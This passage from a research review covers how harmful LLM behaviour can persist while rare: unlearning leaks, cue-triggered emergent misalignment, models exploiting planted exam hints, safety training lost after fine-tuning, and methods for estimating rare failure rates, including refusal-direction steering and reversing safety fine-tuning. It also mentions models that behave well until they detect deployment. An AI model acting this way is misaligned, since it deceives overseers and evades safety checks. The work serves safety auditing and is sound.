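| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| PMC | 1.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Negative preference optimization (NPO) penalises a model for giving the unwanted answers more probability than it did before. Given 128 attempts at each question, the NPO model answered about three quarters of the questions correctly at least once. But the model that had never seen the material did so for 62%, because many questions are about things like an author's genre, which a model can guess in 128 attempts. Counting every correct answer as a leak therefore exaggerates how much the NPO model remembers.

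Comparison with the model that never saw the material gives a fairer measure. After NPO, about 31% of the gap between that model and the original remained when tested with one answer, and about 47% remained with 128 answers. Some knowledge therefore survived, and testing with a single answer understated how much.

Average leak rates can hide leaks that greedy decoding misses. The NPO model leaked on 19.0% of questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of sampled answers. But on the questions that passed the greedy test, 10.7% of the sampled answers leaked. The average rose only slightly because the share of leaking answers on the questions that failed the greedy test fell from 100% to 62.4%.

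Leakage also depended on the sampling settings. With a top-p of 0.2, it barely grew as the number of answers increased, even at temperature 1, but without truncation it grew even at temperature 0.2.

NPO+ENT is especially relevant to output diversity because it adds an entropy penalty that makes the model's answers less varied. It leaked slightly more than NPO at every sample count in the table. NPO+ENT also includes a term that preserves ordinary answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the entropy penalty. Still, the comparison gives no sign that making a model's answers less varied removes information from it.

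The researchers found similar results on MUSE-News, which tests whether a model has forgotten facts from BBC news articles. The score was the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's response. For an NPO version of Llama 2 7B, leak@k rose from 0.23 with one response to 0.94 with 128, close to the original model's 0.97. Guessing may account for some of this as well, since in one published example a model retrained without the articles also gave the right number of job cuts at a telephone company.

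The results on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, were mixed. Leakage rose with more samples for RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal representation of the unwanted material. Multiple-choice results are hard to interpret here because a model guessing at random among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. But leakage also rose when the model wrote its answers freely and a judge compared them with the correct ones, which is better evidence that RMU left some of the knowledge in the model.

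NPO showed no measurable leakage on WMDP. The model's accuracy stayed at 26%, about chance, however many answers the researchers sampled. Its free-form answers were often gibberish, and it chose "Sorry, I don't know the answer" 94% of the time when the researchers added that option. NPO may have removed the hazardous knowledge here, but it also damaged the model's ability to answer questions in the field.

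### One early token can release the rest

A model can be capable of producing an answer but almost never give it because the first few tokens are improbable. Suppose a harmful answer has ten tokens. The model assigns the first one a probability of one in a thousand, and each later token a probability of 90% given the earlier ones. The probability of the whole answer is 0.001 × 0.9⁹, or about 1 in 2,600. Greedy decoding never produces it. But if sampling picks the first token, or someone starts the model's answer with it, the rest follows with a probability of 39%.

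Reisizadeh and colleagues observed this pattern when they asked an unlearned model the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland. After the pound sign, the model gave the correct first digit a probability of 18% and the correct last digit a probability of 86%. These are averages over only two leaking answers, and the researchers sampled 500 answers per prompt. The model probably leaked so rarely because it seldom began its answer with a price.

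The same mechanism could hide other behaviour in post-trained models, since Yang and colleagues found that these models' outputs narrow most at the beginning of an answer. Training that changes only how an answer begins can make a harmful answer very rare without changing what the model writes after a harmful opening.

RULE, the unlearning method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, searches for these rare answers before users encounter them. It starts with ordinary unlearning, then samples the model repeatedly on each question. It adds answers that leak unwanted information to the set to forget, adds good answers to other questions to the set to keep, and trains the model again on both. The researchers repeated this cycle three times, sampling 20 answers per unwanted question in each cycle on TOFU. The whole process took about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning.

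RULE reduced leakage with 128 answers to 4.1% on TOFU, and the model still answered questions about the other authors as well as before. However, the training used the same questions and the same classifier as the test. On MUSE-News, where the researchers wrote new questions for training, RULE was much less effective. It lowered a BLUR-NPO model's leakage score with 128 answers from 0.79 to 0.68, while the score on knowledge the model should keep fell from 0.24 to 0.20.

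The TOFU result also goes beyond forgetting, because a model that had never learned about the 20 authors would be right far more often than 4.1% of the time. The RULE model may have stopped giving informative answers to these questions, or it may have learned to avoid the correct answers, which would mean it still contains information about them. New questions about the same authors could help distinguish between these two explanations. RULE can also miss leaks that are too rare to appear in its 20 samples per question.

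### Behaviour that survives on other prompts

Drawing more answers to the same prompt is a poor way to find behaviour that depends on a cue missing from that prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using emergent misalignment. When researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, it can start to behave badly on unrelated topics, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Adding harmless data to the training had seemed to prevent emergent misalignment.

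Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then sampled 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. For mixtures with up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned. They then asked the same questions but told the model to format its answer as a Python string, so that only the format resembled the insecure code. The rate rose to 22% for the mixture with 20% insecure code and to 25% for the one with 90%.

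The cue can also be unrelated to code. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poisonous ingredients. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to a question about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. A tester who had not seen the training data would have little reason to test prompts about fish.

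The researchers also trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a Python string. The original GPT-4o gave none under the same prompt. The later training made misaligned answers much rarer with both kinds of prompt, but they were still about ten times as common when the prompt asked for a Python string. The same behaviour can therefore be improbable overall and still survive more on some prompts than on others.

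### What returns after further training

Later training may bring a behaviour back even if it is very rare on every prompt a tester tries. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models to misbehave in two ways, suppressing the behaviour, and then training the models again.

The first kind of model cheated on multiple-choice exam questions by following hints in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen it. Its exploit rate is the share of questions it answered correctly without the hint but switched to the hinted wrong answer when given the hint. The second kind of model was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then gave harmful answers to a wide range of open-ended questions without any particular cue.

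He and colleagues compared several ways to suppress the cheating. SFT trained the model on correct reasoning for questions with hints. Gradient ascent made its cheating answers less likely. GRPO rewarded it for choosing the correct answer and penalised it for choosing the planted one. Their own method, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), also starts some answers with part of an earlier cheating response and rewards the model if it still reaches the correct answer. This trains the model to recover from bad openings, which are rare in ordinary GRPO training once most answers begin well.

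The cheating version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had an exploit rate of 70.3%. The table gives its exploit rate after suppression and after three kinds of further training, each applied separately to the suppressed model.

| Method | After suppression | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
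| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

Gradient ascent left an exploit rate of 44.7%. The researchers also tried SFT on recoveries from partly written cheating answers. This lowered the rate to 8.4% at first, but it rose again to 35.4% after 2,000 cheating examples. PEARL used the same kind of bad openings, so the openings alone do not explain its advantage.

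The unrelated reasoning examples are the most informative test of hidden behaviour because they did not teach the model to cheat. They roughly doubled the exploit rate with all three methods. However, GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 26.1% before anyone trained it to cheat, so some of the increase may reflect an ordinary tendency to trust hints rather than the cheating that the researchers added. The test also had only 200 questions, so a rate of 2.0% corresponds to only a few cases.

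Results from training on cheating examples are harder to interpret. Any model can learn to cheat from 2,000 examples, so a return to 35% does not prove that the old behaviour had remained. Proving that would require evidence that the suppressed model learns to cheat faster than a model that had never cheated.

On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, PEARL initially reduced cheating more than plain SFT did, but SFT's effect was more durable. The cheating version had an exploit rate of 71.9%, which SFT reduced to 3.9% and PEARL to 1.6%. After 500 cheating examples, both models were at about 7.5%, but after 2,000 the SFT model cheated much less than the PEARL model. He et al. attribute SFT's durability to its training data, which directly addressed the hints that caused the behaviour.

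A low exploit rate can also mislead when the model has mostly stopped giving usable answers. This happened with gradient ascent on Qwen3-4B, which reduced the exploit rate to 0.6% but left the model correctly answering only 0.7% of the questions with hints.

The evidence for removal is stronger for the model trained on insecure code. SFT reduced its misalignment rate from 29.5% to 3.8%. GRPO and PEARL, each preceded by a short round of SFT, reduced it to 3.2% and 1.0% respectively. Further training on reasoning examples did not bring the behaviour back after any of the three methods. The researchers then trained each model on up to 18,000 more examples of insecure code, and did the same with a GPT-OSS-20B model that had not gone through the earlier training.

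| Model | Before more insecure code | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-OSS-20B | 1.5% | 26.5% |
| SFT | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The PEARL model misbehaved no more often than the ordinary one and was much slower to pick up the behaviour again, so by both measures it met the standard for removal on these questions. Its misalignment rate was also low on 48 other questions, at 1.6% before training on the extra insecure code and 2.0% afterwards. However, slow relearning may mean that PEARL added resistance to the behaviour without erasing its cause. The results from Dubiński and colleagues suggest testing this further by asking for the answers in a format that resembles the insecure code.

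### When is a low rate as good as removal?

A developer might reply that a low enough rate of harmful outputs is equivalent to removal in practice. Expected harm is what matters, and it depends on the number of requests, the probability that each leads to a harmful answer, and how bad the answer would be. If a service receives a thousand relevant requests a year and one in a million leads to a harmful answer, the developer can expect one failure in a thousand years.

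Even a very low rate of harmful answers can matter when a model is widely used. If one in a million relevant requests produces a harmful answer, a model that receives a million such requests a day will give one harmful answer a day on average. This might be acceptable for a rude remark but not for instructions that could help someone kill many people. A determined user can also repeat a request. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, about 6,900 attempts give an even chance of getting at least one. A developer who runs the model as a service may notice such a user, but not if the user has a private copy.

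The rate of harmful outputs applies only to the prompts and sampling settings used to measure it. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request can change the rate by several orders of magnitude. A low average rate is most reassuring when the developer controls the settings, knows roughly what people will ask and can tolerate an occasional failure.

A low rate of harmful outputs can rise sharply after later fine-tuning, even on data without harmful examples. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO to refuse harmful requests. Across three runs on the 520 AdvBench requests, an average of 0.06% of its answers were harmful, equivalent to one in 1,560. After they fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the rate was 75.4%.

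This model is small and old, and some methods last much better, as the PEARL results show. But anyone can fine-tune an open model, and developers often continue to train their own. A low rate can count as removal only for the version tested, so developers need to measure it again after each round of training.

### Is lower diversity the reason these outputs are hard to find?

None of these studies isolates output diversity collapse as the cause of hidden behaviour. Angell and colleagues tested finished models that differ in many ways, while the other experiments mainly varied the training data or the suppression method. A harmful output can become rare because safety training worked on most samples, whether or not the harmless answers became more uniform.

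Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing diversity collapse as a cause, but they study how easily safety training is lost rather than how well harmful behaviour stays hidden. They argue that models learn and lose stock refusals easily because the refusals are so uniform and depend little on the request. About half of Llama 3 8B's answers to a sample of 1,000 harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information". For harmless instructions, the most common five-word opening appeared in only about 1% of answers.

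They then trained the Llama 3 8B base model on either stock refusals or varied answers that explained why each request was harmful. After safety training, the rates of harmful answers on AdvBench were fairly similar, at 41.9% with stock refusals and 35.1% with explanations. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless instructions, the rates rose to 79.8% and 60.6%. The varied answers made the safety training more durable, though much of its effect still faded.

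This fits the idea that uniform refusals are fragile, but the explanations were also longer, closer to the model's usual writing and more specific to each request. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements of the training signal do not separate these causes. They also measured variety between answers to different prompts, not between repeated answers to the same one.

Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same model to the same harm rate on ordinary prompts, one to give varied answers and the other uniform ones. They could then compare how often each copy gives harmful answers across thousands of samples, on unusual prompts, and after further training.

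## How can the frequency of a very rare output be estimated?

Researchers usually estimate how often a very rare failure occurs by collecting examples under conditions where it is common, then correcting for the difference in conditions. The examples may come from a less safe version of the model or from prompts that make it fail more often. This can take far fewer samples than waiting for the model to fail under normal conditions, but the correction depends on assumptions that an auditor often cannot check.

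Plain sampling is expensive. If a model answers a prompt harmfully with probability p and an auditor draws n independent answers, the estimated rate has a relative standard error of

Relative error = √((1 − p)/(n · p))

If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 tries, estimating that rate with a relative error of 30% takes about 110,000 answers, of which about 11 would be harmful. Reducing the error to 10% takes a million answers. Each tenfold fall in the rate multiplies the number of answers needed by ten. The estimate applies only to that one prompt.

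### Drawing answers from a less safe model

Importance sampling draws answers from a second model, called the proposal, that gives harmful answers more often. It then weights each harmful answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models:

Estimate = (1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ | x)/Q(yᵢ | x)

P is the probability that the model under test gives an answer, Q is the probability that the proposal gives it, and k is the number of answers. The term h(yᵢ) is 1 if a judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average because the proposal gives an answer with probability Q and the weight multiplies this by P/Q, which leaves P. This works only if the proposal can give every harmful answer the tested model can give.

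Suppose a model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 draws. In an ideal case, the proposal answers harmfully half the time and gives the various harmful answers in the same proportions as the tested model. Every harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Of 500 answers drawn from the proposal, about 250 will be harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 0.0001, with a relative error of about 4.5%. An auditor using plain sampling, which draws from the tested model itself, would need about 5 million answers to get the same relative error. With only 500, the auditor would see no harmful answers 95% of the time.

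In this ideal case, rarer outputs don't require more samples. If the tested model's rate were one in a billion, the weights would be smaller but the relative error would still be 4.5%.

### Why uneven weights make estimates unreliable

Real proposals do not match the tested model this well. The weight of an answer is a product of ratios, one for each token, so small differences compound. If the tested model gives each of 100 tokens 5% more probability than the proposal does, the answer's weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. A few answers can then dominate the estimate.

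The largest errors come from harmful answers that the proposal rarely gives. Suppose the tested model gives two kinds of harmful answer, A and B, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The proposal gives A half the time but B with a probability of only 1 in 10,000. Each A then has a weight of 0.0001 and each B a weight of 0.5. In about 95% of batches of 500 answers, B never appears and the estimate is about half the true rate. In most of the others, a single B raises the estimate to more than ten times the true rate. The estimates are still correct on average over many batches.

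A batch without B also contains no sign that B is missing, because all of its harmful answers have the same weight. If B made up 99% of the tested model's harmful answers, the estimate would usually be 100 times too low. A less safe model whose own outputs have collapsed onto one kind of harmful answer may therefore be a poor proposal, even if it produces harmful answers often.

Mistakes by the judge can distort the estimate even more. In the ideal example, an ordinary refusal has a weight of about 2, because the tested model almost always refuses and the proposal refuses half the time. If the judge wrongly labels one refusal as harmful, the estimate rises by 2/500, or 0.004, which is 40 times the true rate.

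### How Angell and colleagues build the proposal

Angell and colleagues make the proposal from the tested model by activation steering, which changes the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. They average these numbers, called activations, over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusal. As the model writes, they remove part of its activation along that direction:

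New activation = h − λ · r(rᵀh)

Here h is the original activation, r is the refusal direction scaled to a length of 1, and λ sets the strength from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete removal).

Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but makes the weights less even. Two adjustments bring the proposal closer to the tested model. The first mixes the steered and tested models' probabilities for each token, so that the proposal can give any answer the tested model can. The second uses the steered model for only the first few tokens and the tested model for the rest. The later tokens then have the same probability under the proposal and the tested model, so only the opening affects the weight. The second adjustment should suit post-trained models well if harmful answers are rare mainly because their openings are improbable.

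To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues sample answers to a tenth of the requests under randomly chosen settings. They then pick the proposal that minimises

Loss = −(1/k) Σ wᵢ · h(yᵢ) · ln Q(yᵢ | x)

where wᵢ is the answer's weight under the settings that produced it. This procedure, the cross-entropy method, favours a proposal that often gives the harmful answers the tested model is most likely to give. They use the same settings for every request.

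The researchers compared importance sampling with plain sampling of 10,000 answers per request, using the 313 StrongREJECT requests and five models described earlier. Importance sampling matched the plain estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The researchers also measured how often two models flattered users or invented facts in response to leading but harmless questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

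A 10- to 20-fold saving is useful but far below the 10,000-fold saving in the ideal example. The comparison also provides little evidence about the rarest outputs. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 plain samples would contain one harmful answer on average, and the researchers excluded requests for which those samples contained none. The method estimated a rate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, but plain sampling could not have checked a rate anywhere near that low.

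### Copying promising answers partway through

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which needs no second model. It draws every token from the tested model but does more of its sampling from partial answers that look likely to turn harmful.

For example, an auditor might start 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and pause after a few tokens. Suppose 98 look like refusals and two look promising. The auditor then resamples 50 answers from each group and continues them. The 50 refusals share their group's original weight of 0.98, and the 50 promising answers share 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If five of the promising answers and none of the refusals turn out to be harmful, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. In practice, the auditor repeats the grouping and resampling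 several times as the answers grow.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average whatever signal the program uses to group the answers, and that a good signal only reduces the error. Their signal is either the model's internal activations or a score for the partial text, so an auditor with a suitable score might need only the ability to continue a partial answer. An auditor can also reuse the same samples for a new definition of harm, whereas a proposal built for one kind of harm may miss another.

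Copying can help only after a promising opening has appeared. If every harmful answer starts with a token with a one-in-a-million probability, 500 partial answers will almost certainly include none worth copying. Models whose outputs narrow sharply at the first token are therefore the hardest case for this method.

### Extrapolating from models that fail more often

Extrapolation estimates a safe model's failure rate by measuring the rate in several less safe models and extending the trend to the safe one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) builds on an earlier version, logit path extrapolation. This method blends the tested model's logits, the raw scores it gives to tokens, with those of a less safe variant. It then measures the failure rate at several blends and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate.

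Suppose blends with 40%, 50% and 60% of the tested model fail 10%, 2% and 0.4% of the time. Each 10-point increase in the tested model's share divides the failure rate by five. Four more increases lead to the tested model itself, with an estimated rate of 0.4%/5⁴, or 6.4 in a million. There is no general reason for the rate to keep falling by the same factor over those four steps.

An early test used harmful requests that Qwen3 4B had refused 100 times in a row. The task was to separate the requests it would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would never answer. Logit path extrapolation matched plain sampling that used up to 30 times as many responses. However, the test measured how well the method ranked requests, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately.

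ALE is designed for a model that has had safety fine-tuning, and it reverses the effect of that training. If M is the model before fine-tuning and N the model after it, the probability of the next token u becomes

ln P_α(u) = ln P_M(u) + α · (ln P_M(u) − ln P_N(u)) − ln Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values go beyond the earlier model in the unsafe direction. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and fine-tuning lowered the probability of the insecure one from 1% to 0.1%. At an α of 2, its probability is about 51%.

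ALE then needs an α at which failures are common but the line has not yet flattened. It samples answers at a range of α values and measures each distribution's KL divergence from model M. These divergences roughly indicate the shape of the failure curve without anyone having to label the answers.

Finally, the researchers label one batch of answers at the chosen α. The share of failures gives the height of the line at that point. For the slope, they calculate how quickly the log-probability of each failed answer changes with α. The average over the failed answers estimates the slope of the log failure rate, s, so there is no need to label batches at several settings. The estimate at another value β is

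P(β) = P(α) · exp((β − α) · s)

In the main example, Qwen3 8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens without revealing anything through its running time. At an α of 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, or 12%. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units away. If the slope were 1.5, its failure rate would be about 3 in 100,000. A 10% steeper slope would cut that estimate by more than half, so small errors in the slope change the estimate a great deal over this distance.

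Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 failure rates for which they also had direct counts. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the count in 37 cases. For the 29 rates that came from short pieces of code, the typical error was a factor of 1.36, compared with 1.19 for a version of importance sampling that chose its proposal much as Angell and colleagues did. ALE needed about a quarter as many labelled answers but generated only about 10% fewer answers in total, so it helps most when labelling answers takes more resources than generating them.

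The methods differed more on the other 12 rates, which came from longer code that could fail in several ways. The table shows four of these rates. Coverage is the share of the tested model's failures in the direct count that also appeared in ALE's labelled batch. A ratio of 1 means the estimate matches the count.

| Rate from direct count | Coverage | ALE estimate ÷ count | Importance sampling estimate ÷ count |
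|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.016 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.055 |
| 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 in 10,000 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.86 |

The importance sampling estimate was about 60 times too low in the first row because the less safe model rarely produced the failures that mattered, as with answer B in the earlier example. Importance sampling did better than ALE when coverage was high. An auditor cannot measure coverage without the computationally intensive direct count, but can calculate both estimates from the same batch and treat a large gap between them as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since both were far too low in the second row.

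ALE needs the token probabilities of both models, and it works only if the fine-tuning changed the failure being measured. All the experiments used Qwen3 8B and short pieces of code, and a parser or a set of tests identified the failures. Harmful prose would be harder to label and might take many more forms.

### When the prompt is the rare part

All of these methods estimate the harm rate for a given prompt, but that rate can change sharply when a user rewords the request. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. On a sample of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer within 100 attempts to 11% of the originals, and to 61% when the researchers used the most harmful rewording of each request.

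A model may also give the same answer to a prompt every time and still fail on one prompt in a million. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define low probability estimation as the problem of calculating

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for prompts x drawn from D

D is a precisely specified distribution of prompts, M(x) is the model's output, and C is 1 if the output has the unwanted property. Decoding is greedy, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. One motivation for this approach is that a model might behave well until it detects that it is no longer in training. An auditor could define a range of prompts broad enough to include real use and estimate the chance of a catastrophic output without having to find a prompt that causes one.

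Their experiments were much simpler than this. They used models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of artificial prompt, each made of independently chosen tokens. The unwanted property was that a particular token was the most probable next one. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind to find tokens with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

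Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for prompts that raised the target token's score and weighting the results to correct for the search. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so n activations give n² artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the target token, without having to find a prompt that does. The method assumes that the two parts are independent.

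Importance sampling was more accurate, and all the methods did better than plain sampling, though the simplest only barely did. But searching for a prompt that triggers the output fails if nobody can find one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

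Their measure of accuracy affected which method looked best. For a true rate p and an estimate q, it was

Loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true rates, which an auditor would not have.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) replaced this with a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more an underestimate counts than an overestimate. Without the adjustment, the searches over prompts often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that moves step by step through activation space towards activations that produce the token. It was generally the most accurate method when errors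 in both directions counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate. A safety auditor may prefer overestimates, since an estimate that is too low could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, to predict what will happen when users send many more prompts than a developer has tested. They begin with the per-prompt harm probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score:

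ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores follow one of three known patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then

ln(1/n) = a · Q(n) + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger values of n.

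Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has a harm probability p of 1 in a million, and the worst in a thousand has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The value of −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a harm probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer who had tested a thousand prompts once each might have seen no failures.

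The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts asking for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some of the others were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

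Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. A developer can calculate this with little compute, but it doesn't cover other harmful answers. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled each prompt 100 to 500 times and checked the answers for a keyword. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but the harm probabilities in this test were high enough to measure by repeated sampling.

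The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who adapt to the model would break this assumption, and so might users who find new purposes for it. The largest deployment in the tests was about a thousand times the size of the evaluation, but a real one could be millions of times larger.

### Methods that need only prompts and answers

Importance sampling over prompts can work without access to the model's internals, because the auditor chooses the prompts and knows how probable each one was. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested this on school math problems made from templates with blanks for names and numbers. They began with random values, noted which ones led to wrong answers, and sampled those values more often in the next round. They then weighted the results to correct for the oversampling,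 which gave an estimate of the failure rate over all versions of the problem.

The method works because failures cluster. On one template, 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The models' failure rates were mostly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many answers as the method did.

The saving grew when Kim and colleagues made the model more consistent through majority voting, which removes occasional slips and leaves the problems that the model regularly gets wrong. On one template, the saving rose from a factor of 3.7 with four attempts per problem to 16.4 with 16 attempts. A model whose answers vary little may therefore be easier to measure this way, provided its failures follow a pattern. The search also needs some failures to start from, and the researchers left out combinations of model and template that had too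 few.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that instead looks for increasingly severe behaviour. RareTrap uses a second language model's vocabulary to turn a list of 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt. After testing 1,000 prompts, it keeps the 100 with the most severe results and makes small random changes to their numbers to produce new prompts with results at least as severe. It repeats this until enough answers pass a chosen threshold. Each round is a step with a probability of one in ten, so multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the overall rate.

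The researchers estimated how often an answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 would reach 6,000 tokens. The thresholds for the first three rounds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, each reached by 10% of that round's answers. In the last group, 23.3% of answers reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. This required 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would have found about one such answer.

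Eshra and colleagues tested RareTrap only for answers that were too long or too repetitive. Refusals could be a problem, because if nearly every prompt leads to a refusal with the same severity score, RareTrap cannot rank the prompts by how close they are to producing the rare output. The prompts are also unlike what a normal user would write, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude. Using a different model to construct the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. RareTrap can compare models on the same artificial prompts, but it does not estimate how often users will see a failure.

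### Which method suits which audit?

| Method | What is rare | Access needed | Rates or scale tested | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Answer | Model weights | Down to about 1 in 10,000 | The less safe model gives the same kinds of harmful answer |
| Logit path extrapolation | Answer | Token probabilities of two models | Down to about 1 in 100,000 | The log failure rate follows a straight line |
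| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Answer | Token probabilities before and after fine-tuning | Down to a few in 100,000 | The same, and fine-tuning changed this failure |
| Low probability estimation (Wu and Hilton) | Prompt | Model weights and an exact prompt distribution | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | A search can find failures, or parts of activations are independent |
| Extreme value forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | Prompt | Token probabilities or many repeated answers | Up to about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation | The trend continues and the kinds of prompt do not change |
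| Templates (Kim and colleagues) | Prompt | Answers only | About 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Failures cluster on certain details |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompt | Answers only | Down to about 1 in 4,300 | Severity comes in degrees |

If a model is nearly deterministic, repeated sampling shows almost nothing, but importance sampling can still work because the variety comes from the less safe model. The estimate has to use the real system's sampling settings, so an answer should have a weight of zero if top-p truncation would remove any of its tokens. With greedy decoding, a prompt either always fails or never does, so the only useful rate is the share of prompts that fail. Wu and Hilton's methods, Kim and colleagues' templates and RareTrap all suit this case. Extreme value forecasting does not work if repeated sampling gives a harm probability of zero for nearly every prompt,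 because too few points remain to fit a line. A developer could supply the missing points with estimates from importance sampling.

An outside auditor who sees only the answers cannot use ALE or calculate the ratios needed for importance sampling over answers. For a known type of request with many variations, templates are probably the best choice. If some prompts already produce occasional failures, the auditor can sample those prompts repeatedly and forecast how often the worst prompt will fail at a larger scale. For the overall rate in normal use, there is still no good substitute for plain sampling across realistic conversations, as in deployment simulation.

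None of these options gives a reliable figure for a harmful answer that appears once in a million draws, follows no visible pattern and has no milder forms. The auditor can only report the upper limit from the rule of three, or ask the developer to run importance sampling and share the answers, labels and weights. The weights would show whether a handful of answers determined the result, but not whether the less safe model never produced some kind of harmful answer.

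## Is a low-diversity model harder to red-team?

A low-diversity model is harder to red-team by repeating a prompt, but not necessarily by trying new ones. When the model gives nearly the same answer each time, a tester learns little from repeating the prompt and has to vary its wording or context instead. However, failures are easier to reproduce once found.

### New prompts or new draws?

The table compares the same two models as before, one that always fails on a few prompts and one that sometimes fails on every prompt, but now each has an average failure rate of 1%. It gives the chance that a tester who picks prompts at random will see at least one failure in 100 answers.

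| Test | Always fails on 1% of prompts | Fails 1% of the time on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 answer each | 63% | 63% |
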